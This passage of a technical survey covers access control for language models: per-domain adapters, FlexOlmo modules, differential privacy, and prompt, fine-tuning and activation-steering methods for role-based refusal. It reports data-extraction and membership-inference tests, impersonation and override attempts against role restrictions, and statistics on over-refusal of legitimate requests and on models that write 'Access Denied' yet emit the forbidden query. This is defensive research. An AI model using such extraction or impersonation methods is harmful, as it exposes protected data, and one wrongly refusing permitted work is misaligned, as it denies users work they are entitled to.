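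Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, in *SecureLLM* (2025), used a similar design to test whether a model can answer questions that require facts from more than one domain, which perplexity doesn't measure. They trained one adapter for each of three unrelated databases and loaded only the permitted ones. The model had to turn English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, without the database layouts in its prompt. They scored each query by the number of edits needed to correct it, relative to its size, so zero was perfect. On questions that spanned two or three databases, the combined adapters scored 0.2 to 0.3. An unprotected model trained on all three databases, but not on questions that combined them, scored 0.4 to 1.0. Another unprotected model that was trained on such questions scored zero. The adapters could therefore combine knowledge from separate training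 runs, though imperfectly. The researchers concede that for real database work it would be easier to put the layouts in the prompt.

### Why differential privacy answers a different need

Differential privacy, the best-known mathematical guarantee for sensitive training data, limits how much any single record can affect the result. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise.

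This protection applies equally to everyone, so if the company trained its model this way, human resources would get the same blurred payroll knowledge as the engineers. Tiwari and colleagues want human resources to get the full benefit of the payroll files and engineers to get none.

Differential privacy also weakens as the protected group grows. For a group of n records, the limit becomes e^(nε). Researchers often use ε = 8 for language models, which gives a limit of about 3,000 for one record. The Reddit domains contain between 3,000 and 900,000 samples, so even for the smallest domain the limit is e^24,000, which is effectively no protection. A much smaller ε would help, but the noise it requires would ruin the model. In earlier studies of GPT-2 that Tiwari and colleagues cite, protecting single examples at ε = 8 reduced accuracy by between 1% and 40%.

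Differential privacy is the better choice when millions of people each contribute a little data, since training an adapter for each person would be impractical. Tiwari and colleagues also define a compromise, ε-non-interference, which lets changes in the forbidden domains alter a user's output probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε. Setting ε to zero restores the strict rule. They expect that a small positive ε could improve answers on topics outside a user's permitted domains, but leave the design of such a system to future work.

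### A secret with two copies

Suppose only the payments team may open the company's payments repository, which contains the password to a customer database. A developer copies a settings file containing the password into a repository of test tools that every engineer may open. The adapter for the test tools learns the password. Later, an engineer outside the payments team starts typing a command to connect to the database, and the model completes it with the password.

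This doesn't breach non-interference. If someone had deleted the password from the payments repository before training, everything this engineer may see, including the copy in the test tools, would be the same. The definition therefore requires the model to give her the same output with either training set, and it does. Non-interference restricts access by record, so it doesn't protect a secret that also appears in records she may see. The system worked if the company had designated the payments repository as the protected class, but it leaked protected knowledge if the company had designated the password itself.

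Ordinary file permissions have the same weakness, because the engineer could have opened the settings file herself. But she would have had to know it was there, whereas the model outputs the password just when she needs it. The duplicated projects among the 79 GitHub repositories suggest that copying between domains is common, at least in code.

Non-interference also doesn't cover the public text that the original model learned from. If the password had once appeared on a public website, any user might get it. Non-interference doesn't stop someone from working out a secret from permitted facts either. A company that wants to protect the password itself has to find every copy and move it into the restricted domain, or change the password.

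### FlexOlmo: modules that data holders train themselves

In the design by Tiwari and colleagues, one organisation holds all the data. In FlexOlmo, each protected class belongs to an outside organisation, such as a hospital or a publisher, that keeps its files on its own computers and contributes only trained weights. FlexOlmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, and Shi and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

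Training starts with a public model of 7 billion weights, which Shi and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data holder downloads the model and copies its feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. The holder trains only this copy, called a module, on its own data. The original networks still take part in the calculation, but they and the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, stay fixed during training.

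The module therefore learns to work alongside the public model. Since every holder trains against the same fixed model, the modules can later work together without being trained together. In an experiment with the public data and three closed sets, the average score across the tests was 46.7 with this step and 38.8 without it.

The combined model also needs a router to decide which modules process each token. Every holder supplies one row of numbers for it, which starts as an average computed from 1,000 of the holder's documents and then changes during training. To build the router, the developer stacks these rows together. In each layer, the output is

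y = Σ softmax(r(x)_i) M_i(x), summed over the modules with the highest scores

where x represents the current token, r(x)_i is the router's score for module i, and M_i(x) is that module's output. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights. The full model uses four of its eight modules at a time, counting the public one. During training, a negative adjustment lowers each new module's score, which discourages the router from using it on text outside its speciality.

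Shi and colleagues acted as the data holders themselves, assembling seven collections to stand in for closed data: news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo*, which announced the project in July 2025, invited organisations with sensitive data to take part.

The combined model has 37 billion weights. Each added module has about 4.3 billion, around 300 times as many as the adapters for GPT-2, so the design suits a few institutions better than thousands of company projects.

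### Adding modules and taking them out

The added modules made the largest difference in mathematics and code. Each score below is out of 100, and the average covers 31 tasks in total:

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code | News writing | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 |
| All modules, no joint router training | 51.3 | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
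| All modules, with joint router training | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 |

Shi and colleagues describe the average improvement as 41%, but the averages in this table differ by only about 24%. In the smaller experiment, they also trained two conventional models with free access to all the data. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for the conventional model trained with the same amount of computation and 51.5 for the one trained with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore led to a slightly lower score than the better conventional model's.

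The operator can withdraw a data holder's contribution by deleting that holder's module and its row in the router, without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, and its other scores barely changed. They claim that removing a module guarantees "complete removal of its associated data".

That holds for the version without joint router training. In the joint version, each holder uses its private data to pick out public documents that resemble it, and the developer trains all the router's rows together on the documents they pick. If the news holder later withdraws, the remaining rows still reflect its choice of documents. Tiwari and colleagues warned about this problem with trained selectors, though the trace is likely to be faint here. Leaving out the joint training avoids the problem but lowers performance by 1.1 points on average.

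As with the copied password, facts from the news collection can remain elsewhere, for example in Reddit posts that discussed the same story. The test wouldn't have detected this, because another language model graded the news articles on journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, not on which events the tested model had information about.

Withdrawal also depends on who has the weights. According to Ai2, contributors can decide who uses their data and when, and can deactivate it at any time. An operator can honour a withdrawal on its own servers. But Ai2 has released FlexOlmo's weights for anyone to download, and a contributor can't recall a module from people who already have a copy.

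### Extracting text from a contributed module

Sharing weights instead of files doesn't fully protect the files, since a model can memorise some of its training text. To measure the risk, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and gave the model the first 32 tokens of each. They generated ten 256-token continuations for each document and counted it as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original, character by character.

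| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Separate model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| Model deliberately overtrained on a small data set | 60% |

The last row shows that the attack works when a model has memorized many documents. The first row shows that some documents begin so predictably that a model can complete them without having seen them. The attack extracted about 70 of 10,000 documents (0.7%) from FlexOlmo, and perhaps 10 of those were this predictable. Shi and colleagues expect their other collections to leak less, because the mathematics collection was among the smallest and its module trained on the data three times rather than once.

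An attacker who downloads the weights could force every token through the mathematics module, which might raise the rate closer to the separate model's 1.6%. Shi and colleagues don't report trying this. The test also didn't count paraphrases, so it is of little use to a hospital whose main worry is that the model might reveal a diagnosis in different words.

The router's rows may also reveal something about the private data. In FlexOlmo, each row starts as the average embedding of a holder's private documents, and training then changes it. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that each row directly reveals this average. Its own method blends the average with one from public documents before sharing it. The criticism is somewhat overstated, since training changes the rows, but a row that sends medical text to a hospital's module still necessarily shows what sort of text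 the hospital has.

Shi and colleagues consider FlexOlmo suitable for data holders who can accept a small amount of data extraction. For private or sensitive data, they recommend training the module with differential privacy before sharing it. Each holder can decide separately whether to do this. Differential privacy treats all users equally, but that matters less here because the holder wants to limit what anyone can recover from the weights. They give no results for a module trained this way, so the loss in performance is unknown.

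## Permissioned LLMs: users cleared for several data classes

Separate adapters work best when each person may see only one body of data, but many employees have several clearances. In the earlier example, a finance director might need the model to combine information from the payroll files and the merger papers. Tiwari and colleagues served such users by running several adapters side by side and averaging their predictions, which took several times the computation. Jayaraman and colleagues, most of them at Oracle Labs, compared three other designs in a system called PermLLM, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

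### Activate, Merge and Union

All three designs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common type of adapter. LoRA learns a change to add to the original weights and, to save space, stores the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the full change would take about 16.8 million numbers. At the rank of 64 that Jayaraman and colleagues chose, the two thin tables take about 524,000.

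The simplest design, Activate, trains one adapter for each security domain. An outer system logs the user in, looks up the permitted domains and switches on the matching adapters. If there are several, the model averages their outputs. The adapters interfered with one another so badly that quality collapsed with more than two domains.

Merge combines the same adapters' weights in advance, without further training, to make one new adapter for each set of clearances that users hold. Jayaraman and colleagues tried several merging algorithms and chose one based on singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into its main directions.

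Union trains a new adapter on the pooled data for each set of clearances, so the finance director's adapter would be trained on the payroll files and merger papers together. It gave the best results but requires the most training. Ten domains allow up to 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, including the empty one. Each domain is in half of them, so every payroll file would go into 512 training runs instead of one. If the company later had to delete a payroll record, it would have to retrain all 512 adapters.

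Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations. That seems reasonable, since a company needs an adapter only for each set of clearances that somebody holds.

### Relevant responses and access advantage

Jayaraman and colleagues call a response relevant to a user's domains if the model produced it with the weights changed by training on those domains' data, plus any weights that belong to no domain, such as the original model's. Access control is correct if every response to every user is relevant to that user's domains. A relevant response can still be wrong or off topic, because the definition concerns only which weights produced it.

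An auditor who sees only the responses can't tell which weights produced them, so Jayaraman and colleagues also define a measurable quantity, access advantage. A system achieves an access advantage of α for a set of domains S_u if

E[ relv(f(q), S_u) ⊖ relv(f(q), S_v) ] ≥ α

Here q is a query drawn from the data in S_u, and S_v is a set of domains that doesn't overlap with S_u. The term relv(f(q), S_u) is a score between 0 and 1 for how much the response reveals about the data when the model answers with the weights for S_u. The second term is the score for the same query with the weights for S_v. The symbol ⊖ is a measure of difference, such as subtraction, and E is the average over queries and choices of S_v.

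### One query under two logins

To test the system, an auditor first logs in as someone from human resources, who is cleared for payroll, and asks a question drawn from the payroll files, such as the pay band for a senior engineer. The auditor then logs in as an engineer, who is cleared only for code, and asks the same question. Suppose the answers score 0.9 and 0.2. The system passes if this gap of 0.7 is at least α. If a fault had loaded the payroll adapter both times, the scores would be about equal and the system would fail.

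Jayaraman and colleagues propose two ways to score the responses. One, the Utility Gap Index, is the absolute difference in answer quality between the two logins, averaged over all pairs of domain sets that don't overlap. Quality can be measured, for example, as the share of answers that match the reference word for word. For that measure, the researchers consider an average gap above 0.2 sufficient evidence that access control is working. A system with a partial leak could still pass, for example if it gave human resources 90% correct answers and the engineer 40%.

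The Domain Distinguishability Index relies on membership inference, a family of attacks that estimate whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually from the probability it assigns to the words. In the experiments, the auditor switches on one adapter, say payroll, and runs the attack on payroll text from that adapter's training data and on code from outside it. One version of the index is the chance that a random payroll text gets a higher membership score than a random piece of code. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A stricter version is the share of payroll texts that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of the code.

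Jayaraman and colleagues treat a successful membership attack, normally bad news to privacy researchers, as a good sign because it confirms that the payroll adapter is active and has learned payroll data. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) report an average score of about 0.65 on the same index for their single-topic adapters, but they warn that this shows a lack of privacy. Both readings can be right, since an adapter that separates domains well may also have memorised its training records. That is a problem if some of the people cleared to use the model shouldn't be able to extract those records.

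### Results on five datasets

The experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. The five datasets were:

- WMDP, multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons
- GPQA, graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics
- SimpleQA, short factual questions on ten topics
- RCV1, Reuters news articles from 1996 and 1997
- PubMedQA, questions about medical research, which Jayaraman and colleagues sorted by similarity into ten groups

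The table gives the Domain Distinguishability Index for users with one clearance. The index is based on the Min-K%++ attack, which looks at the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. In each pair of figures, the first is for Llama and the second is for Mistral.

| Dataset | Domains | Training records | Chance of ranking a pair correctly | Share identified at 1% false alarms |
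|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3 | 2,936 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| GPQA | 3 | 360 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 4,089 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| RCV1 | 4 | 45,622 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| PubMedQA | 10 | 200,000 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.31 / 0.93 |

For comparison, Jayaraman and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the domains and named the domain to use in the prompt. Its average chance of ranking a pair correctly was between 0.50 and 0.59, so the index distinguishes separation between domains from an instruction that the model does not follow.

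The Utility Gap Index varied much more. With one clearance, it reached about 0.50 on SimpleQA but was close to zero on PubMedQA. The ten medical groups are so alike that an adapter trained on one does about as well on the others, so the low figure probably doesn't indicate a leak.

The 0.50 on SimpleQA must come from questions that the adapters were trained on. Llama's adapters gave the exact answer to 55% of those questions but only 2% of new ones. A single adapter trained on all ten topics answered 17% of the new questions correctly. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the difference to the small amount of data used to train each separate adapter. This gives some support to the doubts in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* about dividing weights by permission. Using separate adapters reduced performance less on WMDP (49%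 instead of 60% for Llama) and not at all on RCV1.

For users cleared for two domains, the choice of design mattered a great deal. These are the gaps in word-for-word accuracy:

| Dataset | Llama: Activate | Llama: Merge | Llama: Union | Mistral: Activate | Mistral: Merge | Mistral: Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
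| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

In tests on SimpleQA with up to five topics, Merge overtook Activate once a user was cleared for more than two topics, but its gap kept shrinking as topics were added. Union kept its advantage beyond four topics.

A small gap here mostly means that authorised users got worse answers. Merge builds each adapter only from domains the user may see, so it can't leak data from other domains. But if a finance director's merged adapter has lost most of the payroll knowledge, the effect on her is much like an over-refusal, except that she gets a poor answer with no refusal to warn her.

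Averages can also hide a single serious fault. If 89 of the 90 ordered pairs among ten domains had a gap of 0.5 and a fault reduced the last one to zero, the average would fall only to 0.494. Checking each pair separately is difficult because some topics are easier for a model to predict. On SimpleQA, the version with only a prompt instruction averaged about 0.5 on the Domain Distinguishability Index, but with a standard deviation of 0.43 for Llama. Some pairs must therefore have looked almost perfectly separated without any working access control.

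### What adapters lose when combined

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues had already found in *AdapterSwap* (2024) that adapters combine badly. Their motivating example is a hospital where a cardiologist and someone in the finance office both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, while the finance office's draws on payroll and supply costs.

In the experiments, each of 21 websites, including booking.com and npr.org, was a separate access class with its own adapter. The model received the first half of a document from one site, and its perplexity was measured on the second half. A selection step ranked the adapters the user was allowed to use by how well they suited the text.

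| Model | Top adapter, all permitted | Top adapter, correct one forbidden | Top two mixed, all permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Forbidding the correct adapter raised perplexity sharply, as intended, but mixing two permitted adapters raised it even more for three of the four models. Someone with full access could therefore get worse predictions than someone denied the correct adapter. High perplexity alone is weak evidence of protection, because a damaged model and a model that lacks the knowledge both predict the text badly.

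The low figures also reflect memorisation, since the adapters had trained on these documents ten times. In another test, Fleshman and colleagues removed documents from the training data and retrained the affected adapters. Mistral's perplexity on the removed documents rose from 1.4 to 15.4, still well below the 28.2 it scored with another website's adapter. Part of the 28.2 therefore probably came from an unfamiliar writing style rather than missing facts. Keeping one adapter per class also made deletion easier, because it required retraining less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model has.

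Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, four independent researchers, conclude that adapters don't interfere mainly because their changes to the weights overlap in direction, a common explanation. If that were the main cause, a merging method that averages the direction of each change separately from its size should do better than a plain average. On pairs of SimpleQA topics, the plain average and the direction-based method both scored 0.53% with Llama, and they scored 1.24% and 1.23% with Mistral. The researchers suspect that the adapters interact later, as the model processes their combined output.

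This evidence is weaker than it appears. Llama averaged 0.66% on three SimpleQA topics without any topic adapter, so the merged adapters seem to have added nothing. Two methods that both fail completely will tie regardless of why they fail. The size of the loss is also unclear, because the reported benefit of a single-topic adapter is 1.1 percentage points in one table and 11.8 in another. The 11.8 figure covers only three of the ten topics, but that doesn't seem enough to explain a tenfold difference.

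### What the correctness proof covers

Jayaraman and colleagues prove that all three PermLLM designs enforce access control correctly, assuming that the outer system always has the right list of each user's domains and that nobody can tamper with it. During training, each domain's data changes only the adapters assigned to that domain. At login, the system maps the user to the adapters for exactly their domains, so every response comes from those adapters and the original model. No prompt can bring in a forbidden adapter, a guarantee that models trained to refuse don't offer.

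However, the definition of a relevant response seems slightly too loose for Union and Merge. Read literally, it means a payroll clerk could use an adapter trained on both payroll and the merger papers, because that adapter contains weights that payroll data changed. The proof avoids this problem because the system sends each user to the adapter for their exact set of domains, so an engineer building such a system should check that mapping as well as the definition.

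Like non-interference, the proof doesn't cover information already in the original model. If its training data had included rumours about the company's merger from public websites, an engineer could get the target's name without the merger adapter, and the response would still count as relevant.

The experiments don't establish how much the original models knew. Jayaraman and colleagues chose WMDP, GPQA and SimpleQA partly because these datasets postdate the two models' training data, but the questions could still cover facts that appeared in that data. RCV1 is much older than both models, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had trained on it. Because the models' initial predictions were poor, the researchers inferred that the models either hadn't seen the articles or had forgotten them.

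The original model is unlikely to know much about private company files, but it probably knows more about biology, because much of biology is in public textbooks. An adapter can restrict the extra knowledge it learned from a biology dataset, but every user can still access the biology in the original model.

PermLLM doesn't support deep hierarchies of domains that overlap in arbitrary ways, and Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that it scales poorly beyond a handful of domains. They fine-tuned each model only once per setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

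### DOMBA: damping what only one model knows

With separate adapters, an engineer gets no benefit from files she can't open, not even from harmless patterns such as house style. *DOMBA*, a method from Ben-Gurion University, tries to share these general patterns while suppressing the secrets. This gives up non-interference, since restricted files can still affect everyone's output.

The developer splits the access levels into two groups, for example with merger papers in one and payroll files in the other, and trains a model on each. For each possible next word, each model calculates a relative probability, which is the word's probability divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all words in the vocabulary. DOMBA then takes the lower of the two values for each word and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

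Suppose the next word could be the name of the company's merger target. The model trained on the merger papers might assign it a probability 1,000 times that of a typical word, while the other model assigns it only twice that of a typical word. Averaging the two values gives 501, so the output would probably reveal the name. Taking the lower value gives 2, which reveals almost nothing. A common word that both models rate highly keeps its high score.

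The finance director is allowed to know the name, so she needs a different version. For each access level, the developer takes the model that hasn't seen that level's documents and fine-tunes it on them. Both models used for the director have then been trained on the name, so taking the lower value no longer hides it.

The Ben-Gurion team tested DOMBA on recipes for 10 dishes and reviews of 50 films, treating each dish or film as an access level. Distinctive ingredients and cast members' names served as the secrets. An attack tried to tell these secrets from decoys, and a score of 0.5 would mean it did no better than guessing. The figures are given for recipes first, then films.

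| Model | Perplexity on permitted topics | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Separate model for each access level | 27.9 / 54.2 | not tested |
| DOMBA | 16.9 / 42.5 | 0.54 / 0.62 |

DOMBA predicted permitted text almost as well as the unprotected model and much better than the separate models. The attack on film casts still did somewhat better than guessing, so DOMBA leaked slightly, but the worst case was well controlled. Across all the tests, DOMBA never gave a word more than 4.69 times the probability that the less informed of its two models gave it. With ordinary averaging of the two models, the largest factor was about 13 billion.

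The team ran these tests on OpenAI's first GPT model, which has 117 million weights and was trained on a collection of books compiled in 2015. They chose an old model because a recent one would probably already contain the recipes and film casts. The same problem limits the PermLLM proof.

DOMBA also depends on how the developer divides the access levels into groups. If a director's salary appears in both the payroll files and the merger papers, those two levels must go in the same group. Otherwise both models will be trained on it, and taking the lower value won't protect it. If a chain of shared secrets connects all the company's files, no safe split exists. The team expects this to be uncommon because organisations handle documents on many different topics, but hasn't tested this on a real organisation's files.

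Running two models for every request takes more compute. For users with several clearances, the team suggests combining models as Tiwari and colleagues did, but its experiments cover only users with one clearance.

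## Teaching one shared model who may know what

PermLLM controls access by choosing which adapters run for each user. An organisation with many overlapping roles may prefer to run the same weights for everyone, tell the model who is asking and what that person may see, and rely on it to refuse requests for anything else. SudoLM did this with one key and two levels of access. Several groups have since tried it with a full permission table, which lists the roles and what each may open. Companies already keep such tables for their databases.

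### Permission tables over databases

Databases make a good test because each request has a definite right decision. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, EACL 2026) uses Spider and BIRD, two public collections of English questions paired with the SQL queries that answer them.

Each of the 233 databases has four roles. Role 1 may read everything, Role 2 only some tables, and Role 3 every table but only some columns. Role 4 may read a few non-sensitive tables and some aggregated figures. A program chose the visible tables and columns at random, so each protected class is an exact list but may not match what a real owner would hide.

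The model receives the policy as a series of GRANT statements, the commands that give database users their permissions. A separate program works out the right decision by comparing the tables and columns a request needs with those the user may read. If the user lacks access to any of them, the model should refuse. In one published example, a user may see employees' names and departments but not their salaries. The model should refuse this user's request for the average salary in each department, because the calculation needs the salary column.

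Klisura and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, prompting, one model receives the policy and the question, then either writes a query or refuses. In the average-salary example, it wrote the query. In the second, a two-step pipeline, one model writes a query without seeing the policy, and another checks the query against the user's permissions. The checker caught the salary column, but it is also a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments), so it can make mistakes that ordinary database software wouldn't. The third design fine-tunes a model on Spider questions paired with the correct decisions, about half of which are refusals.

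### Wrongful permits and over-refusals

The paper reports precision and recall, counting a refusal as a positive result. The table converts these into the share of forbidden requests that each system permitted and the share of its refusals that were wrong. It covers models prompted without worked examples and fine-tuned models. The paper doesn't give the share of legitimate requests that were refused.

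| Model and design | Spider: forbidden requests permitted | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden requests permitted | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompting | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two steps | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1, prompting | 42.3% | 6.5% | 17.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1, two steps | 12.4% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 23.4% |
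| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 7.8% | 16.1% | 24.6% | 43.4% |
| Mistral-7B, prompting | 43.9% | 35.8% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B, two steps | 15.8% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

With all three models, the two-step pipeline permitted fewer forbidden requests than prompting did, but it still refused many legitimate ones. If half the BIRD requests were forbidden, the GPT-4o-mini pipeline would have refused about 27% of the legitimate requests.

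Much of the improvement seems to come from the checker rather than from splitting the task. On Spider, Llama's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.713 with prompting alone. It fell to 0.656 when Llama checked its own queries and rose to 0.871 when GPT-4o-mini checked them. The Llama checker refused nearly everything, including many legitimate requests.

Fine-tuning produced the best result on Spider. But on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies and wasn't in the training data, more than 40% of the fine-tuned models' refusals were wrong. Even on permitted requests, the fine-tuned Mistral model's queries returned the right result 75.6% of the time on Spider and 34.2% on BIRD.

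Longer policies made all three designs less reliable. Klisura and colleagues sorted the BIRD policies into groups averaging about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. In the GPT-4o-mini pipeline, the share of refusals that were wrong rose from 14% for short policies to 47% for long ones. The paper reports that the pipeline's leak rate also rose, to 33%, but this conflicts with the paper's recall figure, which implies that the system wrongly permitted fewer than 3% of forbidden requests. The increase in over-refusals is therefore better supported than the increase in leaks.

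Some smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" but then produced the forbidden query. A test that checked only for the refusal phrase would count these responses as successes.

### Learning the policy from examples

An organisation can also train the model on examples of who may ask what, instead of putting the policy in the prompt. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) did this for two fictional companies with 20 roles each. In one, 19 people report directly to the chief executive. The other has four departments, whose managers inherit their staff's permissions.

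The questions came from two sources. For one set, software grouped existing instructions by similarity and assigned the groups to roles. For the other, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions to suit each job. The researchers trained on 6,000 examples per version and tested on 1,000. They compared classifiers, which only grant or deny access, with models that either answer or refuse:

| Approach | Grouped instructions: wrongful permits | Grouped instructions: wrongful denials | Invented questions: wrongful permits | Invented questions: wrongful denials |
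|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT Base, a small classifier | 18.3% | 5.5% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B as a classifier | 20.0% | 6.0% | 27.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, answering or refusing | 26.7% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 5.5% |

The wrongful-permit rate is the share of forbidden requests that were permitted, and the wrongful-denial rate is the share of legitimate requests that were denied. The figures are averages, and the rates varied widely between training runs and companies. For the Llama classifier on the invented questions, the wrongful-permit rate had a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points.

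The Llama classifier refused nearly all requests from people whose role didn't exist in the company. It refused only 72% to 80% of requests from people with a real role but the wrong permissions, which is the more likely problem in an office. It also refused fewer than half the requests with a garbled role label, though a login system could easily reject those before they reached the model.

Users also tried to get around the restriction by persuasion, for example by claiming to be the chief executive. The classifier resisted 70% of these attempts on average, and 87% after training on similar ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from the data. Software had drawn some of the boundaries by similarity, so the model had no written rule to learn for them, and a person might also have struggled to predict the right decision.

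### Writing out the authorisation step

*Chain-of-Authorization* trains a model to write its access decision before it answers. The user's permission labels go into the system prompt, and each retrieved document or available tool carries labels too. The model first writes which permission the request needs, then which permissions the user has, and then whether they match. For example, if an engineer asks for a pay band, the model would refuse after writing that the question concerns payroll, that the user has permission for code, and that the two do not match.

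The training examples cover users with the right permission, users with the wrong one, and members of the public with none. The model learns the authorisation text and the final response as one sequence, so no separate program has to decide whether the user is authorised.

The researchers tested the method on WMDP, the weapons-related questions that PermLLM also used. Users with the wrong permission got a forbidden answer in at most 0.14% of cases across the three models. Members of the public got none from Llama or Mistral, but the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered about 6.5% of their questions. Persuasive prompts and other attacks barely changed the rates for Llama and Mistral. These results are much better than those of Almheiri and colleagues, but WMDP has only three permission labels, and biology questions are fairly easy to tell from cybersecurity ones.

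Accuracy for authorised users fell somewhat on harder material. On MMLU, the 57-subject exam, Mistral scored 57.0%, compared with 67.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. These figures don't separate mistaken refusals from wrong answers.

To test whether the written steps affect the response, the researchers inserted a false statement into one step at a time, such as a claim that the permissions didn't match when they did. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, so the authorisation text does influence the answer, at least towards refusal. A false match would be more dangerous, and the experiment doesn't show how often one would cause a leak.

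### Changing the model's internal activations

A model can also enforce permissions without writing anything down. As it processes text, each layer passes lists of numbers called activations to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Changing the activations partway through alters the words the model produces without changing its weights.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2026) introduces AAAC, a method that represents each permission class as a point, called an anchor, in the model's activation space. To compute a department's anchor, the developer runs sample questions for that department through the model and averages the activations at the last word. The middle layers usually separate the departments best, so the developer places the anchors there.

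When a user asks a question, the system measures how far its activations are from the anchor for that user's department. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, it moves the activations by

v = α(c_p − h) − β Σ_j(c_j − h)

Here h is the current activation, c_p is the user's anchor, and each c_j is the anchor of a department the user may not access. The first term pulls the activation towards the permitted anchor, and the second pushes it away from the others. By default, α is 0.6 and β is 0.02. For example, suppose each activation is a single number, with the permitted anchor at 0, one forbidden anchor at 10, and the current activation at 5. The change is 0.6 × (−5) − 0.02 × 5 = −3.1, which moves the activation to 1.9.

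The test used 11,000 synthetic questions across five company departments. The three models had violation scores, based on how often restricted terms appeared in the output, of 0.005 to 0.009, compared with 0.018 to 0.033 when the access rules were in the prompt. Attacks in which the user impersonated another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, down from 28% to 31%. AAAC slowed responses by 10% to 25%.

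It isn't clear that steering caused the drop in violations. In a separate test of the settings, the violation score was 0.013 both with α at its default and with α at zero, which removes the pull. Removing the push didn't change the score either. The refusal threshold may account for much of the drop, but the paper doesn't report an over-refusal rate.

Permit, from May 2026, represents a permission level as a learned change to the activations rather than a point. Sun and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AAAC, found that different access instructions shift the activations along relatively few directions. Permit therefore learns 32 directions that all permission levels share, plus a small transformation for each level:

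z = Rh

h′ = h + αRᵀ(W_k z + b_k − z)

R extracts the 32 relevant values from the activation h. W_k and b_k define the transformation learned for permission level k, and Rᵀ converts the resulting change back to the size of the full activation. α, here 0.5, controls the strength of the change. If one of the 32 values is 2 and the transformation for this level would make it −1, Permit moves it halfway, to 0.5. Training adjusts only R and the transformations, using examples of correct answers for each level.

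The test data consisted of medical and administrative records, with four permission levels for each of four hospital roles. The F1 scores below measure how well the answers reproduced the facts the user was allowed to see:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leak rate | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: leak rate | Qwen2.5 7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
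| Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

Permit seems to have withheld few permitted facts, since Llama's recall was 0.810 with it and 0.807 without any access rules. When users tried to override the restrictions, Permit leaked in 1% of cases, compared with 14% for rules in the prompt. But an output counted as a leak only if it contained matching text from a forbidden field, so an answer that put a 35-year-old patient in her "mid-thirties" could reveal a protected age without being counted.

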